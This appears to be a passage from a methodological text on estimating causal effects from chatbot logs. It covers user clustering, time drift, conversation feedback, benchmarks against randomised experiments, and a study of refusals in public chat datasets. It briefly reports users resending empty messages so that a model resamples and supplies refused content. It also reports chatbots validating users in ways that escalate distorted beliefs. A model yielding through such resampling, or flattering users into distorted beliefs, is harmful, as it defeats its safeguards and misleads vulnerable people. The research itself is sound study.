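The standard errors given earlier assume independent conversations, but heavy users appear in a log many times. If each user has m conversations, and any two of them have correlation c in their contributions to the estimate, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)c. Suppose the 10,000 conversations in the invented log come from 500 users with 20 each, and c is 0.2. The factor is then 4.8, so the standard error more than doubles. The interval for the topic-adjusted gap widens from 0.8 to 2.3 points to about −0.2 to 3.2 points, so the analyst can no longer rule out sampling noise.

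The problem is extreme in the study of 19 users, who contributed an average of over 20,000 messages each. Even if c were only 0.01, the 391,562 messages would carry about as much information as 1,900 independent ones. Moore and colleagues therefore cluster standard errors by participant, which allows for any pattern of correlation among one person's messages. With only 19 clusters, these standard errors can still be too small.

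Repeated users also undermine cross-fitting. If a user's conversations are in both the training part and the held-out part, the crisis model can learn to recognise the user from a name or a favourite phrase. If the company records a crisis once per user and attaches it to all of that user's conversations, the held-out outcome is already in the training data. The harm residuals then shrink towards zero, and so does the estimated covariance, which hides real associations as well as spurious ones. The analyst should put all of a user's conversations in the same fold. This leaves fewer independent units for training and makes the predictions worse, but their accuracy is then measured on users who were not in the training data.

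Clustering by user does not account for model versions. If one release made the chatbot warmer, all conversations on the new version share that change and everything else the developer altered at the same time. An analyst comparing versions has only as many independent units as there were releases, perhaps three or four in a year, however many people used each one.

Time can also be a confounder. For example, a log might cover two equally busy periods. In the first, 10% of replies are warm and 1% of conversations end in a recorded crisis. In the second, 40% of replies are warm and 3% of conversations end in a recorded crisis, because users have become more willing to disclose one. Warmth has no effect in either period, but in the pooled log, a recorded crisis follows 2.6% of warm replies and 1.8% of others.

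Sharma and colleagues had this problem with the rated conversations, which run from late 2024 to late 2025. The rate of moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the period, sharply around June 2025. This roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase took several months. They could not separate the effect of the new models from that of changes in who gave ratings or in how freely people confided in Claude. A shift towards riskier topics did not fully explain the rise, since rates also rose within the riskiest topics.

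Adjusting for date and model version removes confounding by time but reduces overlap, because a version that always replies warmly has no other kind of reply to compare against. Drift also limits what a developer can learn from an old log about the next release. Frauen and colleagues note that models, users and tasks adapt to one another, so future use differs increasingly from past logs.

### Long conversations

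The examples so far have had one reply per conversation. In a longer exchange, the user's state and the chatbot's replies influence each other. Moore and colleagues found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. In the Claude study, the potential for distorted beliefs escalated during most conversations rated moderate or severe, typically as the user sought validation and Claude gave it. A warmth score for a whole conversation therefore partly measures the user's state.

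Randomisation doesn't fully solve this. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine an experiment that assigns people at random to a civil or an uncivil chatbot. A therapist assigned to the uncivil one calms the exchange down, while an internet troll trades insults with it. The experiment identifies the effect of being assigned to the uncivil chatbot, but not the effect of the incivility people experienced, because their own characters helped produce it and may also influence the outcome. Fresh and Shin separate several estimands that "the effect of the conversation" could mean, each of which needs its own assumptions. These include the effects of the opening message, of one later message, of the chatbot's whole policy for replying, and of the conversation that took place.

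An analyst of a log might try to handle the feedback by adjusting for the user's later messages. Besides removing part of a real effect, this can create a spurious one. Suppose half of users are fragile, with a 12% risk of a crisis, and half are robust, with a 2% risk. The chatbot's first reply is warm at random and has no effect on crises. It does make users more open, so the share who write a distressed message next is:

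| | After a warm first reply | After another first reply |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile users | 90% | 50% |
| Robust users | 50% | 10% |

Among users who write a distressed message after the first reply, 64% are fragile if that reply was warm and 83% if it was not, so their crisis rates are 8.4% and 10.3% respectively. Among users who don't write one, the rates are 3.7% and 5.6%. An analyst who adjusts for whether the user's next message is distressed will conclude that warmth prevents 1.9 crises per 100 conversations, when it prevents none. This is selection on a common consequence again, because warmth and fragility both make a distressed message more likely.

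Moore and colleagues' regression of conversation length may have a related problem. After controlling for a message's relative position, they found that conversations continued more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest as after other messages. If relative position means the message's place as a share of the whole conversation, it depends on the conversation's total length, and therefore partly on the outcome. The coefficient would then mostly reflect that such messages occur in long conversations. Moore and colleagues say that these topics could promote heavy use or result from it.

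The analyst can't ignore later messages either. A distressed second message makes a warm second reply more likely and is also a sign of fragility, so it confounds the effect of the second reply. But it is also a consequence of the first reply, and no single regression can treat it correctly as both. Methods for treatments that unfold over time, which the epidemiologist James Robins began to develop in the 1980s, adjust each reply only for what came before it. These methods require unconfoundedness and overlap at every turn.

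Overlap becomes very hard to satisfy when the treatment is the chatbot's warmth across a whole conversation. The median conversation in Moore and colleagues' data had 14 messages, or about seven replies. Suppose the chatbot is warm in 70% of its replies to distressed users, independently at each turn. It would then be warm in all seven replies in 8% of conversations, and in none of them in 0.02%. Among 2,000 distress conversations, the analyst could expect 165 in which the chatbot was always warm and fewer than one in which it was never warm. The analyst could not use a log of that size to find out what would happen if the chatbot were never warm.

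The effect of a single reply is a more realistic target. The analyst picks a turn, adjusts for everything before it and nothing after it, and lets later turns follow naturally from the reply. The effect may be small because it comes from one reply among many, and adding up such effects does not give the effect of a chatbot that is warm throughout. For the first reply, the analyst must adjust for the prompt and whatever the company already knew about the user.

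## Tests against randomised experiments

Unrecorded confounders, selective records and wrong labels can distort an estimate badly or hardly at all, and researchers cannot tell which from the log alone. They can measure the error if they also have a randomised experiment on the same exposure. They estimate the effect from cases in which people or a system chose the exposure, adjusting for the recorded variables, and compare the estimate with the experiment's result. Chance decides who gets the exposure in the experiment, so hidden confounders differ between the groups only by chance.

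The two results can also differ because the nuisance functions fit badly, either estimate is noisy, or the two studies differ in their people, exposure or estimand. A comparison is most informative about confounding when the researchers can rule out these causes.

In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde made the best-known early comparison, between a randomised trial of an American job-training programme and estimates that took their comparison groups from national surveys. Young and Dillon (2026) applied modern methods to his data in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*. All the estimates agreed with the trial when the comparison group came from one survey, but one method's estimate was about $3,000 too low when it came from another.

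### Facebook's advertising experiments

In *Close Enough?* (2022), Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer analysed 663 advertising experiments that began on Facebook in the United States between November 2019 and March 2020. In each, Facebook randomly split the advertiser's target users into a test group, who could see the ad, and a control group, who could not. The median experiment had 7.4 million users. Each experiment could measure several outcomes, such as page views, additions to a shopping cart and purchases, which gave 1,673 effects to estimate.

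Not everyone in the test group saw the ad, so the researchers could estimate each effect in two ways. Suppose 80% of a test group see an ad, 1.08% of the test group buy the product, and 1.00% of the control group do. The difference of 0.08 points must come from the 80% who saw the ad, so the effect on them, the ATT, is 0.08/0.8 = 0.1 points. If 1.2% of those who saw the ad bought the product, then 1.1% would have bought it anyway, and the ad raised their purchases by 9%, which advertisers call the lift.

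For the second estimate, the researchers ignored the control group, as if the advertiser had never run an experiment. They compared users in the test group who saw the ad with those who did not. In the example, 0.6% of those who did not see the ad bought the product, so a raw comparison would suggest a lift of 100%, but the people who saw the ad were already more likely to buy.

To adjust for such differences, Gordon and colleagues used over 5,000 features of each user. These included age, activity on Facebook, interests, past purchases from the advertiser, and Facebook's own prediction of how likely the user was to respond. They estimated the ATT with AIPW, the standard DML estimator, using neural networks for the nuisance functions. They also tried an older method that compares users with similar propensities. The table gives the median lifts:

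| Outcome | Experiment | DML | Propensity matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The DML medians are about three to five times the experimental medians. In about 75% of the 1,673 cases, the DML estimate differed from the experimental one by more than chance could easily explain. DML still came closer to the experiment than the raw comparison did in about four cases out of five. In the other fifth, adjusting for thousands of features left the estimate no better or made it worse. DML removed at least half of the raw error in 52% to 66% of cases, depending on the type of outcome.

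Unusually for such a comparison, both estimates concern the same people, ads and estimand, so differences between populations cannot explain the gap.

### How the delivery system selected people

Facebook fills each advertising slot through an auction. An ad's chance of winning depends on the advertiser's bid, the ad's quality, and the predicted probability that the user will do what the advertiser wants. Facebook therefore tends to show an ad to people who are predicted to buy the product. Users also have to visit Facebook to see an ad, and people who spend more time online tend to do more of the things advertisers measure.

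The researchers had only some of the information behind these choices. They had the predicted probability of a response from the first time the auction considered a user, but the system kept updating its predictions throughout the campaign. Facebook did not keep the full data from each auction. Gordon and colleagues explain that doing so would require a lot of storage and engineering, which a company would struggle to justify when it can run experiments instead.

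They believe the failure is more a problem of data than of models. This is plausible, but their study cannot fully separate the two. They chose the settings for their neural networks on a random subset of cases and used them for the rest, so the settings may have suited some campaigns badly. Overlap may also have been a problem. In the median experiment, 77% of the test group saw the ad, and errors were larger when this share was higher, perhaps because fewer people who had not seen it remained for comparison.

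DML did somewhat better for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. It also did better when few people would have responded without the ad, because there was less selection to correct. Even in these cases, the average percentage error was still high.

### What carries over to AI systems

As in this delivery system, a learned model decides the exposure when a router picks a language model for each query or a chatbot adjusts its tone to the user. That model may use signals that also predict the outcome. If the company stores a summary of the user but discards the signals the model used, an analyst faces much the same problem as the Facebook researchers. Recording many other features would not compensate for the missing ones.

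The parallel has limits, some of which favour the analyst of a chat log. An ad auction depends on rival bids at a particular moment, while a router may use only the prompt and a limited amount of context. A company could store those inputs exactly as the router received them. Exposure to an ad over a month also depends on how often someone visits Facebook, which matters less for the effect of a single chatbot reply. (It would matter a great deal in a study of heavy chatbot use.)

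Selection may also be weaker with a chatbot than with Facebook's system, which is designed to find people likely to produce the measured outcome. A chatbot that is warm to distressed users selects people at higher risk of a crisis only as a side effect, although that effect can still be strong, as it is in the invented log.

The effects in the experiments were small, with medians of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.02 percentage points for early, middle and final steps. Modest differences between users could easily outweigh effects of that size. Serious harms from a single AI reply are probably rare, so an analyst studying them would often face the same problem of finding a small effect among much larger differences between people.

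### A Windows feature released in two ways

Adjustment performed poorly in the Facebook tests, but the results from Microsoft were more mixed. In the first two weeks of December 2022, Microsoft ran an experiment that switched on a new Windows feature for a random subset of devices. During the same two weeks, it recorded data from other devices whose users could choose whether to turn the feature on. Young and Dillon used the second group to estimate the feature's effects and compared their estimates with the experiment's results.

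The experiment included 435,170 devices, of which 2.6% got the feature. The other sample had 445,286 devices, of which 4.5% had the feature because their users had opted in. What the feature does is concealed in the published data, but the data include two measures of device performance. One, called the targeted outcome, is a yes-or-no outcome that the feature was designed to change. The other is a general performance score.

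The users who opted in had their devices in use for an average of 54 hours over two weeks, compared with 38 hours for the rest. Heavy use could make people more likely to discover the feature and could also affect performance, so it is an obvious confounder. The researchers could adjust for usage, device type, manufacturer, region and the kinds of app people used.

They also checked whether the two samples were comparable by looking only at devices without the feature. After adjustment, neither outcome differed detectably between the samples.

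### Trimming, tuning and averaging

Young and Dillon first used a standard rule to remove devices with propensities below 2.6% or above 97.4%, because there was little basis for comparing them. Few people had opted in, so almost all the removed devices fell below the lower limit. Trimming removed 32% of the sample (33% of the devices without the feature and 8% of those with it). The estimand became the average effect among the remaining devices, and the researchers trimmed the experimental sample in the same way.

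Next, they tuned the machine-learning models by trying many settings and choosing those that best predicted data not used for fitting. Gradient boosting, which builds a prediction from many small decision trees, performed best. Finally, they averaged 50 separately tuned models for each nuisance function to reduce the influence of random sample splits.

These steps produced a striking match for the general performance score:

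| Estimated effect on the general score | Opt-in sample | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference, all devices | 1.208 | 0.433 |
| Raw difference after trimming | 0.552 | 0.309 |
| AIPW after trimming | 0.206 | 0.210 |

The raw comparison in the opt-in sample gave an estimate almost six times the experimental benchmark of 0.210. Trimming and augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW) brought the estimate to within 2% of the benchmark.

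The match is less conclusive than it looks, because a bias of 0.19, nearly the size of the effect, could easily have gone undetected. The standard errors are 0.056 for the opt-in estimate and 0.077 for the experiment.

The benchmark also depends on adjustment. Randomisation should make the raw and adjusted differences similar, yet in the experimental column, adjusting the full sample reduces the effect from 0.433 to 0.205. Little-used devices made up 11.5% of those that got the feature and 15.2% of the others. Young and Dillon treat the imbalances as acceptable under a common rule of thumb, but a difference of that size is very unlikely to arise by chance among so many devices. Perhaps the update was less likely to reach devices that people rarely turned on. The two matching figures are adjusted for the same covariates, so they could share a bias from something that neither sample recorded.

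The study gives clearer evidence about the effects of poor modelling. When the researchers replaced the tuned models with worse ones, the estimates generally moved further from the benchmark as the predictions got worse. The worst models brought the estimate no closer to the benchmark than the raw comparison did. One neural network with little tuning predicted who had opted in no better than chance, so it gave AIPW almost no information to use in the adjustment. A random forest with default settings produced an estimate of −55 because some of its predicted propensities were extreme.

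Flexible methods were not always better than simple ones. Linear and logistic regression predicted the data better than several machine-learning models with default settings. After trimming and tuning, all five methods tested, including linear regression, had 95% intervals that contained the benchmark. AIPW was less sensitive to mistakes than the other methods. Without trimming, it was the only one whose interval still contained the benchmark.

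Averaging estimates over different random splits mattered less than trimming and tuning, so an analyst with limited computing time should prioritise those two. The choice of split changed the estimate noticeably, but by much less than the standard error.

### The outcome that adjustment missed

The same procedure failed for the targeted outcome. Young and Dillon estimated that the feature reduced it by 54%, while the experiment showed 43%. (Nearly 99% of devices without the feature had this outcome, so percentages and percentage points are almost the same here.) All five methods gave similar estimates, which barely differed from the raw comparison. Their agreement was not evidence of accuracy, because they all relied on the same covariates.

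The raw rates help to locate the problem. Among devices without the feature, 98.6% had the outcome in both samples. Among devices with it, 60% had the outcome in the experiment, compared with 45% in the opt-in sample. The samples therefore differ mainly in how devices with the feature performed. (These rates imply an experimental effect of 38 points rather than 43. Trimming probably increased it by removing little-used devices, on which the feature had less effect.)

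Young and Dillon suspect an unrecorded confounder. Microsoft's product team supplied a set of covariates that it uses for many analyses. Those covariates may cover the causes of general performance well but omit something specific to the targeted outcome. For example, people might have turned the feature on because they used their devices in a way that made it especially effective.

The exposure may also have differed slightly between the two samples. The feature had been available for some months, so people who opted in may have had it for much longer than the experiment's two weeks, and they had chosen to keep it on. If its effect grows with time, or if people turn it off when it does little, the opt-in sample would show a larger effect even without a hidden confounder. The two samples alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

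An analysis of chat logs could have the same ambiguity. People who choose a companion chatbot and use it for a year have a different exposure from people assigned to use one for two weeks in an experiment. If the chat log analysis and the experiment give different results, the difference might come from confounding, the length of use, or both.

### Why the wrong estimate looked more robust

Young and Dillon also calculated robustness values, which measure how much of the remaining variation in both exposure and outcome a hidden confounder must explain to bring an estimate to zero. They set ρ, the correlation between the confounder's two effects, to 0.5 instead of the worst case of 1. The robustness value was 1.31% for the general score, where the estimate matched the experiment, and 74.8% for the targeted outcome, where the estimate was 11 points off.

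Both values make sense because they depend on how far an estimate is from zero, not on how far it is from the truth. The effect on the general score was only 0.03 standard deviations. A very weak confounder could create or erase an effect that small, but apparently none biased the adjusted estimate. The effect on the targeted outcome was 3.6 standard deviations in the experiment and 4.5 in the opt-in estimate. No plausible confounder could account for all of the opt-in estimate, though something other than the true effect accounted for about a fifth of it.

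The robustness value of 74.8% therefore correctly indicated that the feature reduced the targeted outcome, but not by how much. By the same formula, a confounder would have to explain about 26% of the remaining variation in both the exposure and the outcome to produce the 11-point error. That is still a lot, which makes it more plausible that a difference in the exposure caused part of the error.

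Benchmarking was also misleadingly reassuring. None of the recorded covariates predicted the targeted outcome well, so Young and Dillon took a stronger benchmark from the general score, where total device usage was the strongest confounder. A hidden confounder of that strength would have moved the targeted estimate by only about one point, but the actual error was about ten times as large.

Young and Dillon recommend testing an estimate against values other than zero, such as the smallest effect that would justify the cost of the treatment. This is good advice, but it would not always have helped here. Suppose Microsoft wanted to release the feature only if it reduced the targeted outcome by at least 50 points. The true effect of 43 was too small, but the estimate of 54 would have passed, even after allowing for a confounder as strong as the benchmark.

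### AI in German and Swedish breast screening

The exposure in the Facebook and Microsoft studies was an ad or a software feature. In the German PRAIM study of breast screening, the exposure was the use of an AI system and the outcome was medical. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened with or without AI. Two radiologists read the X-ray images from each examination, and each could decide separately whether to use AI. An examination counted as exposed if at least one of them did.

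The AI system, made by Vara, tagged examinations as "normal" if they looked clearly unsuspicious. If a radiologist found nothing in an examination that the system had rated highly suspicious, it showed a warning and marked the suspicious area.

The radiologists could see the "normal" tags in their worklist before they chose how to read an examination. Some used the AI software to read the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest because it had better tools for examining suspicious cases and made it easier to discuss them with colleagues. As a result, 59.4% of the examinations in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the other group. A raw comparison would make AI look worse at finding cancer because the radiologists used it more often for women less likely to have cancer.

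The researchers had not expected this. They learned of it during data collection, from conversations with the radiologists and the vendor, and changed their analysis. They estimated each examination's propensity, π, from its pair of radiologists and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. They used overlap weighting, which gives each exposed case a weight of 1 − π and each unexposed case a weight of π. If a pair of radiologists used AI for 95% of normal-tagged examinations, each normal-tagged examination they read with AI would have a weight of 0.05, and each one they read without it would have a weight of 0.95.

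PRAIM estimated an average effect with weights proportional to π(1 − π), like the partially linear coefficient described earlier, so radiologists who almost always or almost never used AI had little influence on the result. It used logistic regression for the propensities and did not use DML, but its causal interpretation also depends on unconfoundedness.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues chose overlap weighting after a simulation, reported in *Simulation-based selection of a propensity-score weighting approach* (2024). They generated data in which the radiologists' choice of software depended to varying degrees on the normal tag. The unadjusted analysis and ordinary inverse-probability weighting were clearly biased. Overlap weighting and trimmed inverse-probability weighting were nearly unbiased, but trimming gave wider intervals. The simulation shows that overlap weighting can correct for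 selection on the recorded tag, but not that radiologists ignored other signs of cancer when they chose their software. Vara funded the study and employed some of its authors.

### What the Swedish trial can confirm

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the table, "recall" means the woman was asked to return for further tests.

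| Per 1,000 women | PRAIM, raw | PRAIM, adjusted | Swedish trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found with AI | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Cancers found without AI | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Recalls with AI | 44.5 | 37.4 | 20.9 |
| Recalls without AI | 38.4 | 38.3 | 19.4 |

In PRAIM, adjustment increased the apparent gain in cancer detection from 8% to 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). AI was associated with 16% more recalls in the raw data but 2.5% fewer after adjustment (interval 6.5% fewer to 1.7% more). The Swedish trial found a 29% gain in detection (interval 9% to 51%) and 8% more recalls (interval 1% fewer to 17% more).

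The detection results agree in direction, and their intervals overlap widely. For recalls, the estimates point in opposite directions, but neither study clearly shows a change. This is encouraging for AI-supported screening. As a test of PRAIM's adjustment, it is weak, because the two studies differ in several ways that could change the effect:

- The Swedish trial used a different AI system, Transpara, which sorted examinations by risk. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate risk, and two read those with high risk. In PRAIM, two radiologists read every examination, and often only one of them used AI.
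- PRAIM covered women aged 50 to 69. The Swedish trial mainly covered women aged 40 to 74.
- PRAIM involved 119 radiologists and X-ray machines from five manufacturers. The Swedish trial involved 16 radiologists and machines from one manufacturer.
- Without AI, German radiologists recalled about twice as many women per 1,000 as Swedish ones, so there was more room to reduce recalls.
- PRAIM's overlap weights emphasise radiologists who used both kinds of software. The Swedish result is an average over all the women in the trial.

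If hidden confounding made PRAIM's estimate too low, one of these differences could offset the error or add to it. The apparent agreement has also weakened over time. Eisemann and colleagues compared their 17.6% with an interim Swedish result from about 80,000 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that this interim analysis found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a gain of about 20%. The gain rose to 29% in the full trial, although PRAIM's data and methods had not changed.

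Eisemann and colleagues also ran a placebo analysis, which should show an effect of zero if the adjustment worked. The result was 0.8%, which they took as a sign that no confounding remained. But the interval was −9.9% to 11.6%, which is compatible with a bias more than half the size of the estimated gain. Some radiologists may also have switched software after noticing something suspicious that the normal tag did not capture. That would leave more cancers in the comparison group and make the benefit of AI look too small.

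The Swedish trial later measured an outcome that matters more to patients than detection at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted the cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the woman's next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. PRAIM's 2025 results cannot be checked against these figures because they do not include cancers diagnosed between screenings.

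A direct test would randomly assign whether the AI is used in some examinations at the German sites, while radiologists continued to choose whether to use it in the others. The randomised and non-randomised estimates would then concern the same AI system and similar women, and the researchers could give them the same weights.

### Direction, size and warning signs

Adjustment gave the right direction for both Windows outcomes, and PRAIM, like the Swedish trial, found that AI increases cancer detection. But it is easy to get the direction right when selection exaggerates a real effect, as it did in the Windows data, where the raw comparison also had the right direction.

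Exposures that do almost nothing are a harder and more relevant test for a certificate that rules out confounding. Gordon and colleagues ranked the early-step outcomes at Facebook by their experimental lift and divided them into ten groups. In the second-lowest group, the median lift was 0.7% in the experiments and 22% in the DML estimates. This is the same kind of error as in the invented log. DML can also make a small benefit look like a harm. In one group of final-step outcomes, the median lift was 3.7% in the experiments and −7% in the DML estimates.

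The size of an effect is even harder to recover. Adjusted estimates recovered it for the general Windows score, within the precision of that experiment, but they overestimated the effect on the targeted outcome by about a quarter and typical advertising lifts by much more. A developer weighing a feature's benefits against its harms could not safely use estimates with errors like these.

Observational data may rank groups correctly by effect size even when the estimated sizes are wrong. Young and Dillon divided the devices into groups by features such as usage and manufacturer. In the experiment, the average reduction in the targeted outcome ranged from 23 points in the least affected group to 46 in the most affected. The opt-in data gave 41 and 56 points for the same two groups, and put the groups in the same order. A developer might therefore be able to use a log to decide which users to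 study first, even if estimates from it exaggerate the effect on all of them. This would fail if hidden confounding were much stronger in some groups than in others.

Standard diagnostics gave unreliable warnings. Young and Dillon note that their model could barely predict the targeted outcome among devices with the feature, which suggested that important causes were missing. Poor prediction is a reason for caution, but an outcome can be hard to predict without being confounded. At Facebook, better predictions of exposure or outcome did not consistently go with smaller DML errors. Judged by their robustness values, the accurate Windows estimate looked more doubtful than the inaccurate one.

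Knowing how people came to be exposed was more useful. The Facebook researchers knew that the auctions used information they did not have. The PRAIM team discovered the most serious flaw in its original analysis by talking to radiologists. Young and Dillon explained why the standard covariates might miss causes of the targeted outcome, although only after seeing the experiment. For a chat log, the people who built the system may know which signals influence its replies and which of those the company discards. An analyst should ask them before trusting an adjusted association, even one that appears robust.

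## A log study that uses the model's own randomness

A chatbot's language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a program called the sampler draws one at random, so the same model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and comply with it in another. The random draw does not depend on who is asking, so if an analyst could isolate the refusals due only to that draw, no hidden confounder could explain what followed them.

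Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, applies this idea to public chat logs, using cross-fitted AIPW. The exposure is a refusal in the model's first reply, and the outcome is whether the user sends another message. When refusals drive people away, users go without an answer and the operator loses some use of its service, but nobody is injured, and the refusal may have been right. (Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, had already studied refusals in nearly 50,000 comparisons between models, but with users' votes as the outcome.)

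### The two logs

The study covers 354,127 English conversations with 15 models from 2023 to 2025. Kireyev divides them into 19 groups, each containing one model's conversations from one dataset or sample. Nine groups come from LMSYS-Chat-1M and ten from WildChat.

For *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected a million conversations from a free website where people could try and compare 25 models. They describe most of the users as hobbyists and researchers. They left duplicates in the data and suspect that scripts submitted some of the near-identical prompts in bulk.

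To collect the conversations in *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT, with no account needed, to anyone who agreed to have their conversations published. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests this may have attracted people who wanted to push the model's limits with explicit or prohibited requests. They may react to a refusal quite differently from a chatbot company's average customer, and Kireyev warns against applying the size of the estimates to consumer products.

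Even a simple outcome, such as whether the user sends another message, is hard to measure in these logs. Zhao and colleagues stored each exchange separately and later linked exchanges into conversations using their text, IP addresses and browser details. If a link failed, a user who continued would appear to have left. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains only complete exchanges, which *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) confirmed for the English conversations. A follow-up message that got no reply would therefore be missing.

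A user who starts a new conversation and tries again also counts as lost. In one of Kireyev's examples, the same IP address sent GPT-4-Turbo the same prompt twice in a month. The user abandoned the conversation in which the model refused and continued the one in which it complied. If the refusal came first, the user had only moved to a new conversation.

### From a conversation to an estimate

Kireyev's procedure has four steps:

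1. Label each first reply as a refusal or not, using the language model GPT-5.4-mini, or a classifier called WildGuard where that model gives no label.
2. Keep the conversations whose opening prompt scores above 0.01 on OpenAI's moderation classifier, which rates text for sexual, violent and other sensitive content.
3. Describe each prompt by its moderation score and an embedding of 1,024 numbers. These are the covariates.
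4. Predict refusals and further messages from the covariates with gradient boosting and five-fold cross-fitting, then compute the ATT with AIPW.

Here the ATT is how much refusals changed the share of refused users who wrote again. Studying only the first reply avoids the feedback between user and chatbot that complicates longer conversations.

Ten conversations with the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo contain the same prompt, word for word, asking for an episode of a children's series in which a character hypnotises her cousin. The model refused nine times and complied once. After one of the refusals, the user sent no further message. The outcome model predicted a 29.3% chance of another message if GPT-4-Turbo had complied. Refusals make up 16.32% of this group's conversations, so this conversation contributes (0 − 0.293)/0.1632 = −1.80 to the ATT. The user who got a compliant reply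 also sent no further message, although the predicted chance was 37.1%. With a propensity of 0.497, that conversation contributes +2.24. The average of all 36,410 contributions is −0.134, an estimated drop of 13.4 percentage points in the chance of another message.

This example also clears up an inconsistency in the study. The main text says that the study estimates the ATT but prints the ATE formula, and an appendix says that the headline estimates average the printed formula. Kireyev produced the example by rerunning the released code, and reports that this reproduced the published loss of 13.39 points. In the example, the refused conversation contributes −1.80, whereas the ATE formula would give −0.32. The published figures therefore appear to be ATTs, and the printed formula appears to be a mistake. An analyst who copied it would estimate the effect of refusing every risky prompt compared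 with refusing none, including prompts that the model almost never refuses.

### Why identical prompts are like an experiment

Let C stand for everything that influences a model's first reply apart from the random draw: the prompt, any hidden instructions, the model version and the sampling settings. Once C is fixed, only the sampler decides whether the model refuses, so

(Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ A | C

This is unconfoundedness, and here it follows from how the software works, without any assumption about people. Users who send identical prompts may differ in patience or mood, but those differences can't affect the random draw.

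Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, call each such draw a micro experiment. They prove that it can identify causal effects, even with hidden confounders, if the log also contains an output that the system could have shown but didn't, and the relative probability of the two outputs. In one of their examples, a system tailors its output to a trait that the log does not record. Adjusting for recorded covariates then gives a biased answer, and the bias grows as the tailoring gets stronger, but the comparison based on the random draw stays correct.

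Neither public log contains the other replies the models might have given, so Kireyev has to compare replies from different conversations. This works best if the prompts are identical and the rest of C is the same. WildChat comes close to this, because at least 99.6% of the conversations in each group used the same sampling settings, and almost all used the same model version.

LMSYS-Chat-1M is less suitable. Users could adjust how random the replies were, and the released data do not record their settings. The Vicuna-13b group also mixes several versions of the model, with no record of when the website switched versions. Two people who sent identical prompts may therefore have had different chances of being refused, for reasons related to who they were or when they used the website.

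### What the study found

Thirteen groups met Kireyev's standards for precision, which included at least 500 refusals and a 95% interval no wider than 12 points. The table gives the estimated change, in percentage points, in the share of refused users who wrote again. For the last column, Kireyev instead paired each refused conversation with a similar one in which the model complied, matching on both the embedding and the moderation score.

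| Group | AIPW estimate (95% interval) | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **LMSYS-Chat-1M** | | |
| Llama-13b, without chat training | 0.3 (−1.2 to 1.8) | 1.5 |
| Vicuna-13b | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) | −1.6 |
| Vicuna-33b | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) | −12.8 |
| Koala-13b | −3.1 (−6.4 to 0.2) | −10.6 |
| **WildChat, general traffic** | | |
| GPT-4o | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) | −8.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.0 (−2.4 to 0.4) | −1.5 |
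| **WildChat, extra risky prompts** | | |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 8.2 (−5.9 to 22.2) | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) | −2.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −4.9 (−11.5 to 1.8) | −6.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.2 (−0.7 to 0.3) | −0.1 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) | −30.6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, November 2023 | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) | −11.9 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, January 2024 | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) | −3.8 |

Seven groups show statistically significant losses, from 2.9 to 17.4 points. The other six intervals include zero. GPT-4.1-mini's interval is narrow enough to rule out a loss of even one point, while GPT-3.5-turbo's extends from a moderate loss to a large gain.

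Adjustment made a large difference in some groups. In the Koala-13b data, users who were refused were 21 percentage points less likely to write again than other users, but adjustment reduced this gap to 3 points. Refusals are more common for riskier prompts, and people who send those prompts are less likely to continue whatever the reply.

Repeated users make the GPT-3.5-turbo estimate much less certain. If we treat all 29,936 conversations as independent, refusals appear to increase further messages by 8.2 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 10.3. When Kireyev allows for repeated users, identified by scrambled IP addresses, the standard error is 6.55 times as large. Each address has only about three conversations on average. If every address had exactly three, all equally variable, the standard error could grow by a factor of at most 1.7, so a few very heavy users must dominate the estimate.

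Their behaviour also explains why a refusal might seem to keep people engaged. In this group, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message makes the model draw a new reply, and in a spot check the new reply often contained the content the model had just refused. Of the messages with text, 78% repeated the request or tried to get around the refusal. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different addresses, the increase fell to 1.9 points (−3.5 to 7.3).

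IP addresses identify people imperfectly. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which analyses a later release of WildChat, removed 3,099 addresses that probably belonged to shared networks. Those addresses accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. Zhao and colleagues found that some users' addresses changed during a conversation. If one heavy user appears under several addresses, even the wider intervals may be too narrow.

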